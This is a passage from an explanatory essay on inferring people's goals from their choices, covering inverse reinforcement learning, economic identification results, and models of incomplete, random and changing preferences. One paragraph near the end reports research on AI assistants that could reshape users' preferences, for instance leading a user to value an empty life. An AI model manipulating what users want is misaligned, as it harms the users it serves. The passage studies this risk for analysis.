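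Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others. Whatever an adviser does, there is some goal for which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake. One NeurIPS reviewer thought this part of the paper added little to Everitt's theorem.

The result assumes that any goal is possible, including the exact opposite of a plausible one, and it concerns the worst case. An adviser who is 99% sure that the driver wants safety can make him wear the belt on every trip, with an expected loss of only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 points per trip. The theorem is no reason for the adviser to doubt that 99%, but he can't have learned it from the driving alone.

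### Assumptions about what counts as a value

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. These assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

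Some normative assumptions become useful if we can see how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence convinces her that his cards are better. Her call is the same either way. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half. That would suggest she wants the money. We would still have to know that the part of her brain we labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

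Armstrong has suggested a more general assumption of this kind. Suppose one part of a person's mind models the situation and passes the facts it identifies as relevant to a second part, which judges how good each option is. We could treat these facts as bearing on the person's values, and count anything else that influences the judgement as a bias. Suppose our driver is more likely to leave his belt off on short trips and when a cheerful song is playing. If his mind passes on the length of the trip but not the song, the song's influence is a bias. Another driver could behave identically while his mind passed on the song but not the length of the trip, and we would then have to say that he valued the music.

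This matches many of our intuitions about bias, but it can lead us to mistake a bias for a value or a value for a bias. A superstitious man may deliberately consider whether the date is unlucky, although he would be embarrassed to call that one of his values. A mother may drive more gently without thinking about it when her child is asleep in the back, and few people would call that a bias.

People interpret each other in similar ways, and we could rely on that instead. Armstrong also used this similarity to explain why people agree about what counts as a bias. Almost everyone thinks that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. We could therefore treat other people's judgements as evidence of what someone wants. Most people would say that our driver wants to live, which would then count in favour of the ordinary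 account. But this approach helps least where people disagree, as the Americans and Indians did, and people with similar minds may also make similar mistakes about each other.

### Learning how a person goes wrong

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how the wrong assumption about a bias can lead us to infer the wrong goal. If we know that people underestimate how long their work will take, we can infer that he wanted to finish on time, but if we assume that he just overvalues immediate rewards, we might conclude that he enjoys writing all night.

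Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases from data instead of specifying them beforehand. They simulated walkers on small grids with rewards on some of the squares. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of them also made random errors. They trained a neural network to learn how each kind of walker planned and to infer the rewards from that. They then checked how much reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred goal.

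| What the method assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The walker plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The walker plans well but makes random errors | 79.7% |
| We know the walker's goal in some tasks and can learn the bias from those | 89.5% |
| The walker is close to sensible, and we learn the goal and bias together | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how sensible the walker is | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The network had 8,000 examples of each kind of walker, but without a starting assumption that the walker was roughly sensible, it inferred almost nothing useful about the rewards.

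Learning a bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was imprecise. With walkers who planned perfectly, it collected 86% to 87% of the possible reward, while an exact model of perfect planning collected 98.1%. When the same walkers also made random errors, the exact model's assumption no longer held, and it collected less than 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that a practical method would have to combine what we know about human biases with what we can learn from data. They did not test real people, and better networks could narrow the gap with the exact model.

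We could apply the idea to our driver by having him play a betting game for money and learning from it how he misjudges small risks. We could then allow for the same misjudgement when interpreting his use of the seat belt. This assumes that he wants only money in the game, and that he treats risk the same way in the game and in the car. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way even across similar tasks. The Alcoa employees' insurance and retirement choices agreed only weakly, which suggests that the assumption would often fail for tasks as different as betting and driving.

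### Starting from a model that is slightly wrong

Any model of how people choose will be wrong in some respect, so we need to know which errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this for several standard models, including one that assumes people choose perfectly. If that model is wrong in any way, it no longer guarantees that the goal we infer has the same best actions as the person's real goal.

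Another common model assumes that people make random errors, but fewer when more is at stake. If one option is better than another by d points, the odds of choosing it are e^(βd), where β measures how careful the person is. Suppose our driver leaves his belt off on 70% of trips in town. The odds are 7 to 3, so βd is about 0.85. If β is 1, leaving the belt off is better by 0.85 points, and if β is 2, it is better by 0.42. A mistake about β changes the estimated size of the difference, but not which option he seems to prefer.

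Skalse and Abate proved that this model correctly identifies the best actions as long as people take the best action more often than any other, regardless of exactly how their errors are distributed. But our driver may leave his belt off on most trips because he underestimates the danger, and the model would then infer that he prefers to drive without it. The model is much more robust to random mistakes than to systematic ones, and most of the biases psychologists study are systematic.

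None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $600 now and a holiday in three years, and a reward loses 10% of its value to her for each year she has to wait. The holiday will then be worth 600 ÷ 0.9³, or about $823, to her when she takes it. An analyst who assumes a 20% yearly loss will calculate 600 ÷ 0.8³, or about $1,172. If he uses this figure to book holidays for her, he will pay too much.

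These results set a demanding standard, because the inferred goal must have exactly the same best actions as the true one. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount rate would usually give a nearly correct goal, but they left that question open. In a later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors about the goal, but the errors shrank as the model improved. That is encouraging if we can tell whether a model of human choice is improving. Better predictions aren't enough to tell us, since the three accounts of our driver already predict the driver's choices perfectly.

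### What economists can separate

Economists face a similar problem when they try to work out why people make particular choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine what a person values, what she expects to happen and how heavily she discounts the future. But if researchers can treat some of these as known, they may be able to infer the rest. For example, a tennis player presumably wants to win, so researchers can use her serves to study what she believes about her chances. This is harder outside sport, where few choices have such an obvious goal.

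Insurance is a harder case. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) found that households' choices of deductible made sense only if the households gave small probabilities much more weight than their numerical value warranted. Neither loss aversion nor a dislike of disappointment could explain the pattern by itself. In a 2011 version of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that loss aversion and probability weighting both act like a distortion of the odds. They could detect the distortion in the data, but could separate its two sources only by making strong assumptions about their mathematical form.

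A household that overestimated its chance of a claim would show the same distortion. We would expect it to change its mind if we told it the true figure, but a household that already knew the figure and gave it extra weight would not. An experiment could therefore help to tell the two apart.

A person's choices from a wider range of insurance policies can sometimes separate her beliefs about risk from her dislike of it. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) does this without assuming that people's beliefs are accurate.

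A menu with several deductibles could distinguish two women who would pay the same to take the first dollar off a $1,000 deductible. The first has $2,000, thinks the chance of a claim is 5%, and has utility equal to the logarithm of her wealth. With the full deductible, a dollar matters twice as much to her after a claim, so she would pay about 9.5 cents to remove the first dollar. Once only one dollar is left, a claim hardly affects her wealth, so she would pay just 5 cents to remove it. The second woman doesn't mind risk but thinks the chance of a claim is 9.5%, so she would pay 9.5 cents for every dollar. This method depends on expected utility, however. If the first woman weights probabilities, her 5 cents reflects the weight she gives to a claim rather than the chance she believes in.

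People may also choose badly because learning about their options takes effort. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study buyers who know some facts about each option, such as its price, and decide how much effort to spend learning the rest. In this kind of model, the odds that a buyer picks the better option depend on what she was already inclined to choose and on the option's advantage divided by the cost of information. An advantage of $40 with an information cost of $20 produces the same odds as an advantage of $20 with a cost of $10.

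To tell these cases apart, researchers need something that changes one part of the decision but not the others. A clearer leaflet, for example, might make an insurance policy easier to understand without changing what it covers. Kristensen and Zhu prove that with enough such variation, researchers can recover the systematic parts of both the value and the cost, even if they don't know what buyers believed beforehand. They can also recover those beliefs if they can observe all the ways in which buyers differ. Otherwise, they have to assume that the beliefs aren't too far from the truth. Without any such restrictions, they can learn very little.

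Inattention can even make a person with one clear ranking look as if she has none. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two options either because the options are about equally good or because an important difference is hard to notice. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is better than C. The difference between B and C is obvious, but A's advantage over C is hard to see. If we measure how strongly people favour the better option in each pair, we might get 0.1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and only 0.15 for A over C.

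No set of scores fits these figures, because the gap between A and C should be 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. A method that spreads the discrepancy evenly scores A at 0.08, B at 0.30 and C at −0.38, so it ranks B above A even though people favoured the better option in all three comparisons. Xing found similar inconsistencies, larger than chance would explain, in people's votes on which of two language models gave the better answer.

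Xing also proved that no number of such comparisons can separate what people value from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default. In a separate experiment on perception, response times and where people looked gave useful information that their choices did not. These measurements help only if we assume something about how they relate to value, such as that people answer faster when two options differ more.

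### Judging welfare without a hidden goal

Even if we can't find the goal behind a person's choices, we might still be able to say what would be good for him. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to do this using only his choices. Roughly, x is better for him than y if he never chooses y when x is available. If he sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the method doesn't rank them.

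The job candidate chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose he also picks A when the dean offers him all three contracts. He never takes B when he could have A, or C when he could have B, so Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks A above B and B above C. But he has chosen each of A and C when the other was available, so the method leaves that pair unranked, and the cycle disappears. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions their method never produces a cycle.

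They also describe it as the criterion that ranks the most options without ever overruling a person's choices. In a survey, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that this approach avoids assumptions about people's underlying objectives that we might never be able to verify. We can use the method without choosing between our three accounts of the driver.

The drawback is that the method often can't rank the options when we most want advice. Suppose a driver wears his seat belt when his car chimes and not otherwise. If we treat the chime as irrelevant to his welfare, the method ranks neither choice as better for him. If he never uses a stiff belt when he could have a comfortable one, the manufacturer can conclude that comfortable belts are better, but it still won't know whether to install the chime.

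Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements that make the method more decisive. For example, we could ignore the choices a driver makes while he is misinformed about the danger. If he always wears a seat belt when he knows the facts, then wearing one counts as better for him under the refined method. Whether he was misinformed is a factual question, but we also have to decide that choices based on false beliefs shouldn't count. That seems easy to accept. It is much less clear whether we should ignore choices he makes when he is tired, frightened or in love.

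Other behavioural economists still try to recover the preferences hidden by a person's mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

A cafeteria customer might take cake when cake is placed first, and fruit when fruit is placed first. Even if he knew everything about both foods, paid attention and had perfect self-control, he might still have no settled preference between them, because knowledge, attention and self-control don't guarantee one. Bernheim and Rangel's basic method leaves cake and fruit unranked in this case, but the cafeteria still has to put one of them first.

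### What further evidence could settle

Experiments can't rule out any of the three accounts of the driver, whether as a perfect planner, a perverse planner or someone acting out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the driver would respond to any question, warning or offer, and all three accounts can fit those responses. For example, if the driver starts wearing his belt in town after hearing about the danger, someone who thinks he is a perfect planner can say that he gets 1 point for wearing a belt after a warning.

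If we assume that the driver is roughly sensible and that his goal doesn't change whenever he learns something, the same experiment becomes very informative. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about people whose biases we don't know. A biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another with differently scaled rewards, so the paper proposes intervening in the situation instead of only watching. Telling our driver the true risk would show whether ignorance explains his behaviour, and giving him a more comfortable belt would show how much the nuisance matters.

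Other cases remain hard even when we know all the relevant facts. Suppose an advertising campaign persuades the driver that only cowards wear seat belts. He stops wearing one on the motorway too, and says he is glad. He may now value boldness more than safety, or he may want what he always wanted and the campaign has overridden it. Both explanations fit his behaviour before and after the campaign. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case of manipulation.

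We could find out whether the campaign lied to him, and whether he would go back to wearing a belt if he knew the truth. But the campaign may have been truthful, and he may still approve of his new attitude after hearing all the arguments. We couldn't then learn whether the campaign had wronged him by watching him drive for another year. We would have to decide which ways of changing a person's goals are acceptable, and whether his old goals or his new ones should count.

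## Models that give a person several, incomplete or changing preferences

The driver who stopped wearing his seat belt after an advertising campaign may have had one goal before the campaign and another after it. Other people may hold several rankings of their options at once, or have no settled ranking. Economists and philosophers have built models for all these cases. Because these models don't assume a single goal, they need another way to predict what a person will do.

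### Several rankings

The job candidate who chose contract A over B, B over C and C over A can't have a single ranking of the three, but he might have one ranking by title and another by pay. The title ranking puts the full professorship (A) first, the associate professorship (B) second and the assistant professorship (C) last, and the pay ranking is the reverse. If he also picks A when the dean offers all three, he follows the title ranking every time except when he chooses between A and C alone.

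In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed explaining a person's choices with a set of rankings. According to *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), their model fits if every option the person picks is the best one available by at least one ranking in the set. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler then asked how few rankings are enough, and one is enough only if a single goal fits the choices.

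The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices is informative only if it is low, because n − 1 rankings are always enough for n options. Suppose a man has ten job offers, and Z is one he doesn't pick when all ten are available. Each of the other nine offers gets a ranking that puts it first, Z second and the rest in any order. Whenever he picks one of the nine, the ranking that starts with it explains his choice. Whenever he picks Z, at least one of the nine must be unavailable, and the ranking that starts with the missing offer puts Z above everything that is left. Nine rankings are therefore enough, whatever he picks from each set of available offers.

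Nine rankings can fit any pattern of choices among ten offers, so we learn nothing about the candidate when they fit his. Finding that two were enough would be a real discovery. Kalai and colleagues showed that as the number of options grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need the maximum number of rankings approaches 100%. But with only three contracts, the maximum is two, so we would need other evidence that the candidate cares about title and pay.

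*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* adds the objection that the same rankings can fit very different behaviour. The title and pay rankings disagree about every pair of contracts, so they fit whichever contract the candidate picks from a pair. The only choice they rule out is B when all three contracts are available. They therefore fit 16 of the 24 possible patterns of choice (2 × 2 × 2 × 3).

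To predict his next choice, we need to know when he goes by title and when by pay. Perhaps he chooses between two offers by pay if the salaries differ by at least $1,000, and by title otherwise. We could test this by offering him a lectureship, with a lower title than C, at $6,500. If the rule is right, he will take it over B, which pays $1,000 less, but not over C, which pays only $500 less. The model works best when we can observe what determines the ranking, like the time of day for a smoker who puts health first before breakfast and cigarettes first after dinner.

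### When neither option is better

A person may also be unable to rank two options at all. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann argued that completeness, the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options, was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. People break the other axioms too, but he thought a rational person had reason to obey those. He found it much harder to see why a rational person must satisfy completeness.

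We can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. A person prefers one option to another if and only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Suppose a woman scores a move to Sydney once for its effect on her career and once for its effect on her family, and a $1,000 bonus would add 0.1 to both scores. She would then prefer moving with the bonus to moving without it.

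| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 8 |
| Move | 8 | 4 |
| Move with a $1,000 bonus | 8.1 | 4.1 |

Moving is better for her career and staying is better for her family, so she prefers neither. This differs from indifference, because if she found the two options equally good, a $1,000 bonus for moving would make her prefer to move. She prefers moving with the bonus to moving without it, but she still can't rank it against staying, because moving with the bonus scores 4.1 for her family and staying scores 8. The bonus would have to exceed $40,000 before moving was better on both counts.

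We could remove the deadlock by averaging the two scores, as Pettigrew does with a person's present and future selves. But we would then have to assume how much weight she gives each score, and she may not have such weights.

Her failure to respond to a small bonus could also mean that she knows exactly what she wants but not how likely she is to get it. Suppose life in Sydney is worth 9 to her if her new job lasts and 2 if it doesn't, and staying is worth 6. Moving is better if the job has more than a 57% chance of lasting. If she can say only that the chance is between 40% and 80%, moving is worth between 4.8 and 7.6, and she can't rank it against staying. Finding out more about the employer could settle the question for her, but it wouldn't help someone torn between career and family.

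*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes a person who holds several beliefs as having multiple selves. If she considers one option at least as good as another only when all her beliefs support that ranking, her preferences are transitive but can be incomplete. If one supporting belief is enough, her preferences are complete but may not be transitive.

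The same thing happens if either her career score or her family score is enough to make one option at least as good as another. Moving is then at least as good as staying because of her career, and staying is at least as good as moving with the bonus because of her family. Transitivity then requires moving without the bonus to be at least as good as moving with it, but moving with the bonus scores higher on both career and family. Letting either score decide therefore compares every pair of options but doesn't produce a ranking.

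### How a forced choice can look like a mistake

A woman who can't rank moving against staying must still do one or the other. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who makes such choices by weighting her several utility functions, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. They prove that her choices will look like those of someone with a single utility function who makes random errors.

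Suppose our mover gives her career an average weight of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rest of the weight to her family. She chooses to move whenever the weight on her career is above 0.5. That is one standard deviation below the average, so she chooses to move on about 84% of occasions. Each time, she chooses the better option by the weights she has then, and she has no underlying ranking that would make any of these choices a mistake. An observer who assumes that she has one utility function would conclude that she slightly prefers moving and chooses wrongly about one time in six.

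Her other choices can show whether she is error-prone or has two utility functions whose weights vary. At her average weights, moving scores 6.2 and staying 5.8, a gap of 0.4, while the bonus is worth only 0.1. If she were error-prone, and her errors had the same spread for every pair of options, she would choose the move with the bonus over the same move without it only about 60% of the time. If she has two utility functions, she takes the bonus every time, because it is better for both her career and her family. We could also build an error model in which she always takes the bonus, but if she hesitates only when her aims conflict, her hesitation doesn't look like carelessness.

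Benavoli and colleagues prove what would follow if people's weights varied in this way, but they did not test whether the weights do vary. They are concerned with AI systems that learn from people's choices, because developers often ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that they can't compare the two. In their model, a machine that treats the resulting reversals as errors, and is certain of its estimate of what the person wants, never leaves the decision to her. They recommend letting people report that two options are incomparable. People might also give that answer when two options are merely too similar to tell apart, which the paper treats as a separate case. The bonus can help distinguish these cases too, because someone who can't rank two similar options should be able to once we improve one of them noticeably.

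### A person as a committee

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, has suggested modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee changes its situation only if no member objects. In this model, a person who can't rank two options keeps the one she already has.

If our mover is at home, the committee member who cares about family vetoes moving to Sydney. If her employer had already sent her there, the member who cares about her career would veto coming back. Where she ends up therefore depends on where she starts, which no single utility function over the two places can explain. No one can drain her money as the dean drained the candidate's, because she accepts a swap only if it is at least as good for both members. A series of swaps therefore can't bring her back to where she started with less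 money.

But a committee with vetoes can miss good opportunities. Suppose a training course would add 4 to her career score and take 1 from her family score, while a shorter working week would do the reverse. The committee would reject each option if it considered them separately, even though taking both would raise each score by 3. Members who could make deals would accept the pair, and the more deals they made, the more the committee would act as if it had a single utility function. Wentworth himself later argued that such committees face pressure in this direction. People do seem to make such bargains with themselves, although this doesn't show that they contain anything like committee members.

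The philosopher Richard Bradley uses a similar device, which he calls avatars, to describe how people form new preferences. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a student who hasn't decided between two courses has one avatar that values biology at 10 and sociology at 5, and another with the numbers reversed. When she settles on biology, she loses the second avatar. Strohmaier and Messerli think avatars are useful for modelling but doubt that they exist in anyone's mind, since holding several complete sets of utilities and probabilities would be an enormous mental burden.

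### Preferences that vary at random

Someone who surfs on some weekends and sees friends on others may have tastes that vary with her mood, rather than be making mistakes or struggling to compare the two. A random preference model replaces her single ranking of the options with a probability distribution over rankings. On each occasion one ranking applies, and she picks the available option that is highest in it. Economists also use the model for populations, where the distribution describes the share of people who have each ranking.

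Even if we know exactly how often she picks each option, we generally can't determine the distribution of her rankings. The economist Peter Fishburn showed this in 1998 with an example, adapted here. Suppose she ranks her activities one way on half of her weekends and another way on the other half.

| | Half of weekends | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | Surfing, friends, office, housework | Friends, surfing, housework, office |
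| Bottom halves swapped | Surfing, friends, housework, office | Friends, surfing, office, housework |

Both rows predict the same frequencies whichever activities are available. When she can either surf or see friends, she splits her weekends evenly between them. If only one of those is available, she always chooses it, and if neither is, she splits her time evenly between the office and housework. But in the top row she prefers the office to housework exactly when she prefers surfing to friends, while in the bottom row she prefers housework to the office when she prefers surfing. To tell the rows apart, we would have to see her make both choices in the same mood.

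Restricting the kinds of ranking she can have may solve the problem. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if every ranking orders lotteries by expected utility, choice frequencies determine the distribution of rankings. With prizes of $0, $50 and $100, we can set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100 at 1, so her ranking on any day depends only on the utility of $50. Suppose that on 70% of days she chooses a certain $50 over a 60% chance of $100, and on 20% of days she chooses it over an 80% chance. The utility of $50 is then above 0.8 on 20% of days and between 0.6 and 0.8 on another 50%. We can recover the rest of the distribution by varying the chance of winning. Fishburn's swap is impossible here, because someone who maximises expected utility makes the same trade-offs among bad lotteries as among good ones.

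Lin (2026) asked in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* whether this still holds for people who depart from expected utility, as many do when faced with Allais's choices.

| What every ranking must follow | Do choice frequencies determine the distribution? |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility, three prizes | Yes |
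| Weighted expected utility, four or more prizes | No |
| Betweenness | No |

A disappointment-averse person compares each prize with the value of the whole lottery and gives less weight to prizes worth more than that. If she gives the better prize half as much weight as the worse one, an even chance of a prize worth 1 or a prize worth 0 is worth 1/3 to her instead of 1/2. Under weighted expected utility, the weight given to a probability depends on the prize. Both models belong to a broader class called betweenness, which requires only that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two.

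We can in principle measure how both caution and fear of disappointment vary, which is encouraging. But weighted expected utility is also a small departure from expected utility, and its identification fails once a fourth prize is added. Lin leaves open what separates the models that can be identified from those that can't. Even the positive results assume that we know the exact choice frequencies for every set of lotteries, and that each choice is the best one according to the person's preferences at that moment. If some choices are mistakes, we again have to separate goals from errors.

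A random preference model can also fit someone who hardly seems to have preferences. A man who ranked his activities in one order on half of his days and in the opposite order on the rest would fit it perfectly. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) argues that such a model describes a rational individual only if its utility functions cohere in some way. This matters less for a population, since two people can reasonably have opposite tastes.

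### Preferences that change

A person's preferences may change permanently, for example when she moves to Sydney, rather than varying temporarily with random moods. Models of preference change try to describe how one ranking of options replaces another.

Suppose a woman ranks home above Sydney and Sydney above Buenos Aires. After a holiday in Buenos Aires, she prefers it to home. She can't add this preference to the others without creating a cycle. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff propose that she change her ranking as little as possible. Two rankings put Buenos Aires above home while reversing only two of her three original comparisons: Buenos Aires, home, Sydney; and Sydney, Buenos Aires, home. To choose between them, Hansson adds that an experience makes some preferences easier to change than others. The holiday presumably does this for her preferences about Buenos Aires but not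 for her preference for home over Sydney, so she should adopt the first ranking.

Bradley's own model uses utilities and probabilities to show how a change in one value affects others. Suppose a woman values having close friends at 6 and having none at 0. She has a 90% chance of having close friends if she stays at home and a 30% chance if she moves, and moving adds 3 whether or not she has close friends.

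| Value of close friends | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 |

If a person who preferred to stay where she lives comes to care less about friendship, she will prefer to move, even though her beliefs and what moving offers her have not changed.

Some models of preference change start from a change that has already happened in a person's preferences, so they can't be used to predict whether an experience such as a holiday will change her mind. Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain some changes by the reasons a person has in mind. Suppose a woman is choosing between staying home near her family and moving to Sydney for her career, and she always gives family more weight. She prefers home when she thinks about both, but Sydney when she thinks only about her career. Her preference changes even though she weighs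 the reasons the same way. Strohmaier and Messerli object that, in Dietrich and List's model, a person can never change how she weighs reasons. Someone who now counts mathematics against a university course could stop caring about it, but she could never come to love it.

Strohmaier and Messerli propose that people are more committed to some preferences than to others, and that an experience changes a preference only if it is intense enough to overcome that commitment. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics by the same amount and then see a patient die. The experience has an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment is 6, so he switches to physics. Paris's commitment is 8, so she stays in medicine.

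Commitment to a preference, meaning how hard the preference is to change, is different from how strongly someone wants the thing. Most people would do little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to make them prefer the smaller sum. A fickle lover may have a strong desire that disappears within days.

When several preferences would have to change together, their commitments add up. Suppose the woman who went to Buenos Aires has a commitment of 5 to preferring home over Sydney, 3 to preferring home over Buenos Aires, and 2 to preferring Sydney over Buenos Aires. Moving Buenos Aires to the top breaks commitments totalling 3 + 2 = 5, while moving home to the bottom breaks commitments totalling 5 + 3 = 8. She should therefore move Buenos Aires to the top if the holiday had an intensity of at least 5, and otherwise keep her old ranking.

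These numbers are hard to determine. If our only evidence that the patient's death outweighed Doyle's commitment is that he switched, we haven't explained why he switched. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity, but they acknowledge that measuring intensity and commitment accurately would be very hard. The model still makes a prediction without exact numbers. If Paris keeps her preference after the death, she should also keep it after a milder experience that pushes her the same way, provided her commitment hasn't weakened. If a bad exam then makes her switch to physics, that is evidence against the model unless she found the exam worse than the death.

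These models do not settle which of a person's successive preferences an adviser should serve. In 2024, Micah Carroll and co-authors examined this question for AI assistants that can influence what their users want. They compared several standards and found that each either gave the assistant a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious.

A woman deciding whether to move to Sydney, for example, may prefer to stay now but be glad of her new life once she has moved. An assistant that serves her present tastes will talk her out of a change she may have good reason to want. One that serves her later tastes will recommend Sydney, but if it could turn her into someone who valued an empty life in front of the television even more than she would have valued life in Sydney, it would do that instead. An assistant that acts only when her present self and all her possible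 later selves agree would avoid this, but it could hardly ever help her with a decision that might change her.

### One utility function as an approximation

A defender of the single goal can accept that people have conflicting, incomplete and changing preferences and still think that one utility function is usually the best place to start. Suppose a woman buys coffee at the same café every morning. We could describe her as having a habit of walking to that address, or as wanting coffee. If the café closes, someone with only the habit will still walk there and have no reason to look elsewhere, while someone who wants coffee will find another café. If we know what a person wants and believes, we can often predict what she will do in a situation we have never seen her in.

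This defence works only if we keep the utility function simple, because a complicated enough one fits any behaviour. It is also weaker where people follow rules. The rule "she never takes the last apple" predicts a person's behaviour as well as a utility function that assigns the right value to every way she could get an apple, and the rule is shorter.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) describes people's choices with a fairly simple function. In the experiments, people chose between two ways of dividing payoffs between themselves and a stranger, with each payoff ranging from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 526 possible formulas for a person's utility and chose one with seven parameters, including concern for the stranger and dislike of being ahead or behind. They fitted it separately to each person and allowed for random errors. Most people put some weight on the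 stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. Going by those weights alone, a person wouldn't give up 1 point even if the stranger gained 4, but she would help the stranger if she lost nothing by it.

Participants also predicted one another's choices. Stanley and colleagues found that these predictions fitted a model in which people estimate where another person lies on a continuous scale for each motive. This model fitted better than more than 15,000 others in which people sort each other into types. This suggests that we find something like a utility function useful for understanding each other. It isn't evidence that each person has only one utility function, because the rival models also gave each type fixed motives. The game also leaves out intentions, reputation and anything that might change a player's values.

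It would be fairer to compare the models' predictions about choices we didn't use to fit them. Suppose we have fitted all of them to a woman's past decisions about jobs at home and in Sydney, and an employer now adds $1,000 to a Sydney offer.

| Model | What else we need to know | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function with errors | How often she errs | She is slightly more likely to accept |
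| Several rankings | Which ranking applies today | She accepts if it is career and declines if it is family |
| Utility functions that must all agree | Where she lives now | She stays where she is |
| Random preferences | Whether her moods still vary as they did | She accepts slightly more often, and just as often next year |
| Changing preferences | What has happened to her since | She may accept if something has changed her mind |

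More flexible models will usually fit a person's past choices better, but that is a poor reason to prefer them. Nine rankings can explain every choice a man has made among ten job offers without predicting his next one. A single utility function that gets one in ten of his past choices wrong may be far more useful if it predicts new choices about as well. We should add a second ranking, or a change of preferences, only when it improves predictions of choices that weren't used to fit the model. By that standard, one utility function may be enough for a person's choices in a single game, but not for all of her insurance choices.

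The test is hardest to apply to the mover, who may choose between home and Sydney only once. We would have to rely on smaller choices with the same conflict, such as whether she turns down overtime to have dinner with her parents. If she always turns it down at rates up to $40 an hour and always accepts at $45, she has a fairly precise trade-off between money and family, and one utility function may describe her well. If her answer changes from week to week at rates anywhere between $20 and $200 an hour, we shouldn't expect to predict from a $1,000 bonus whether she will go.
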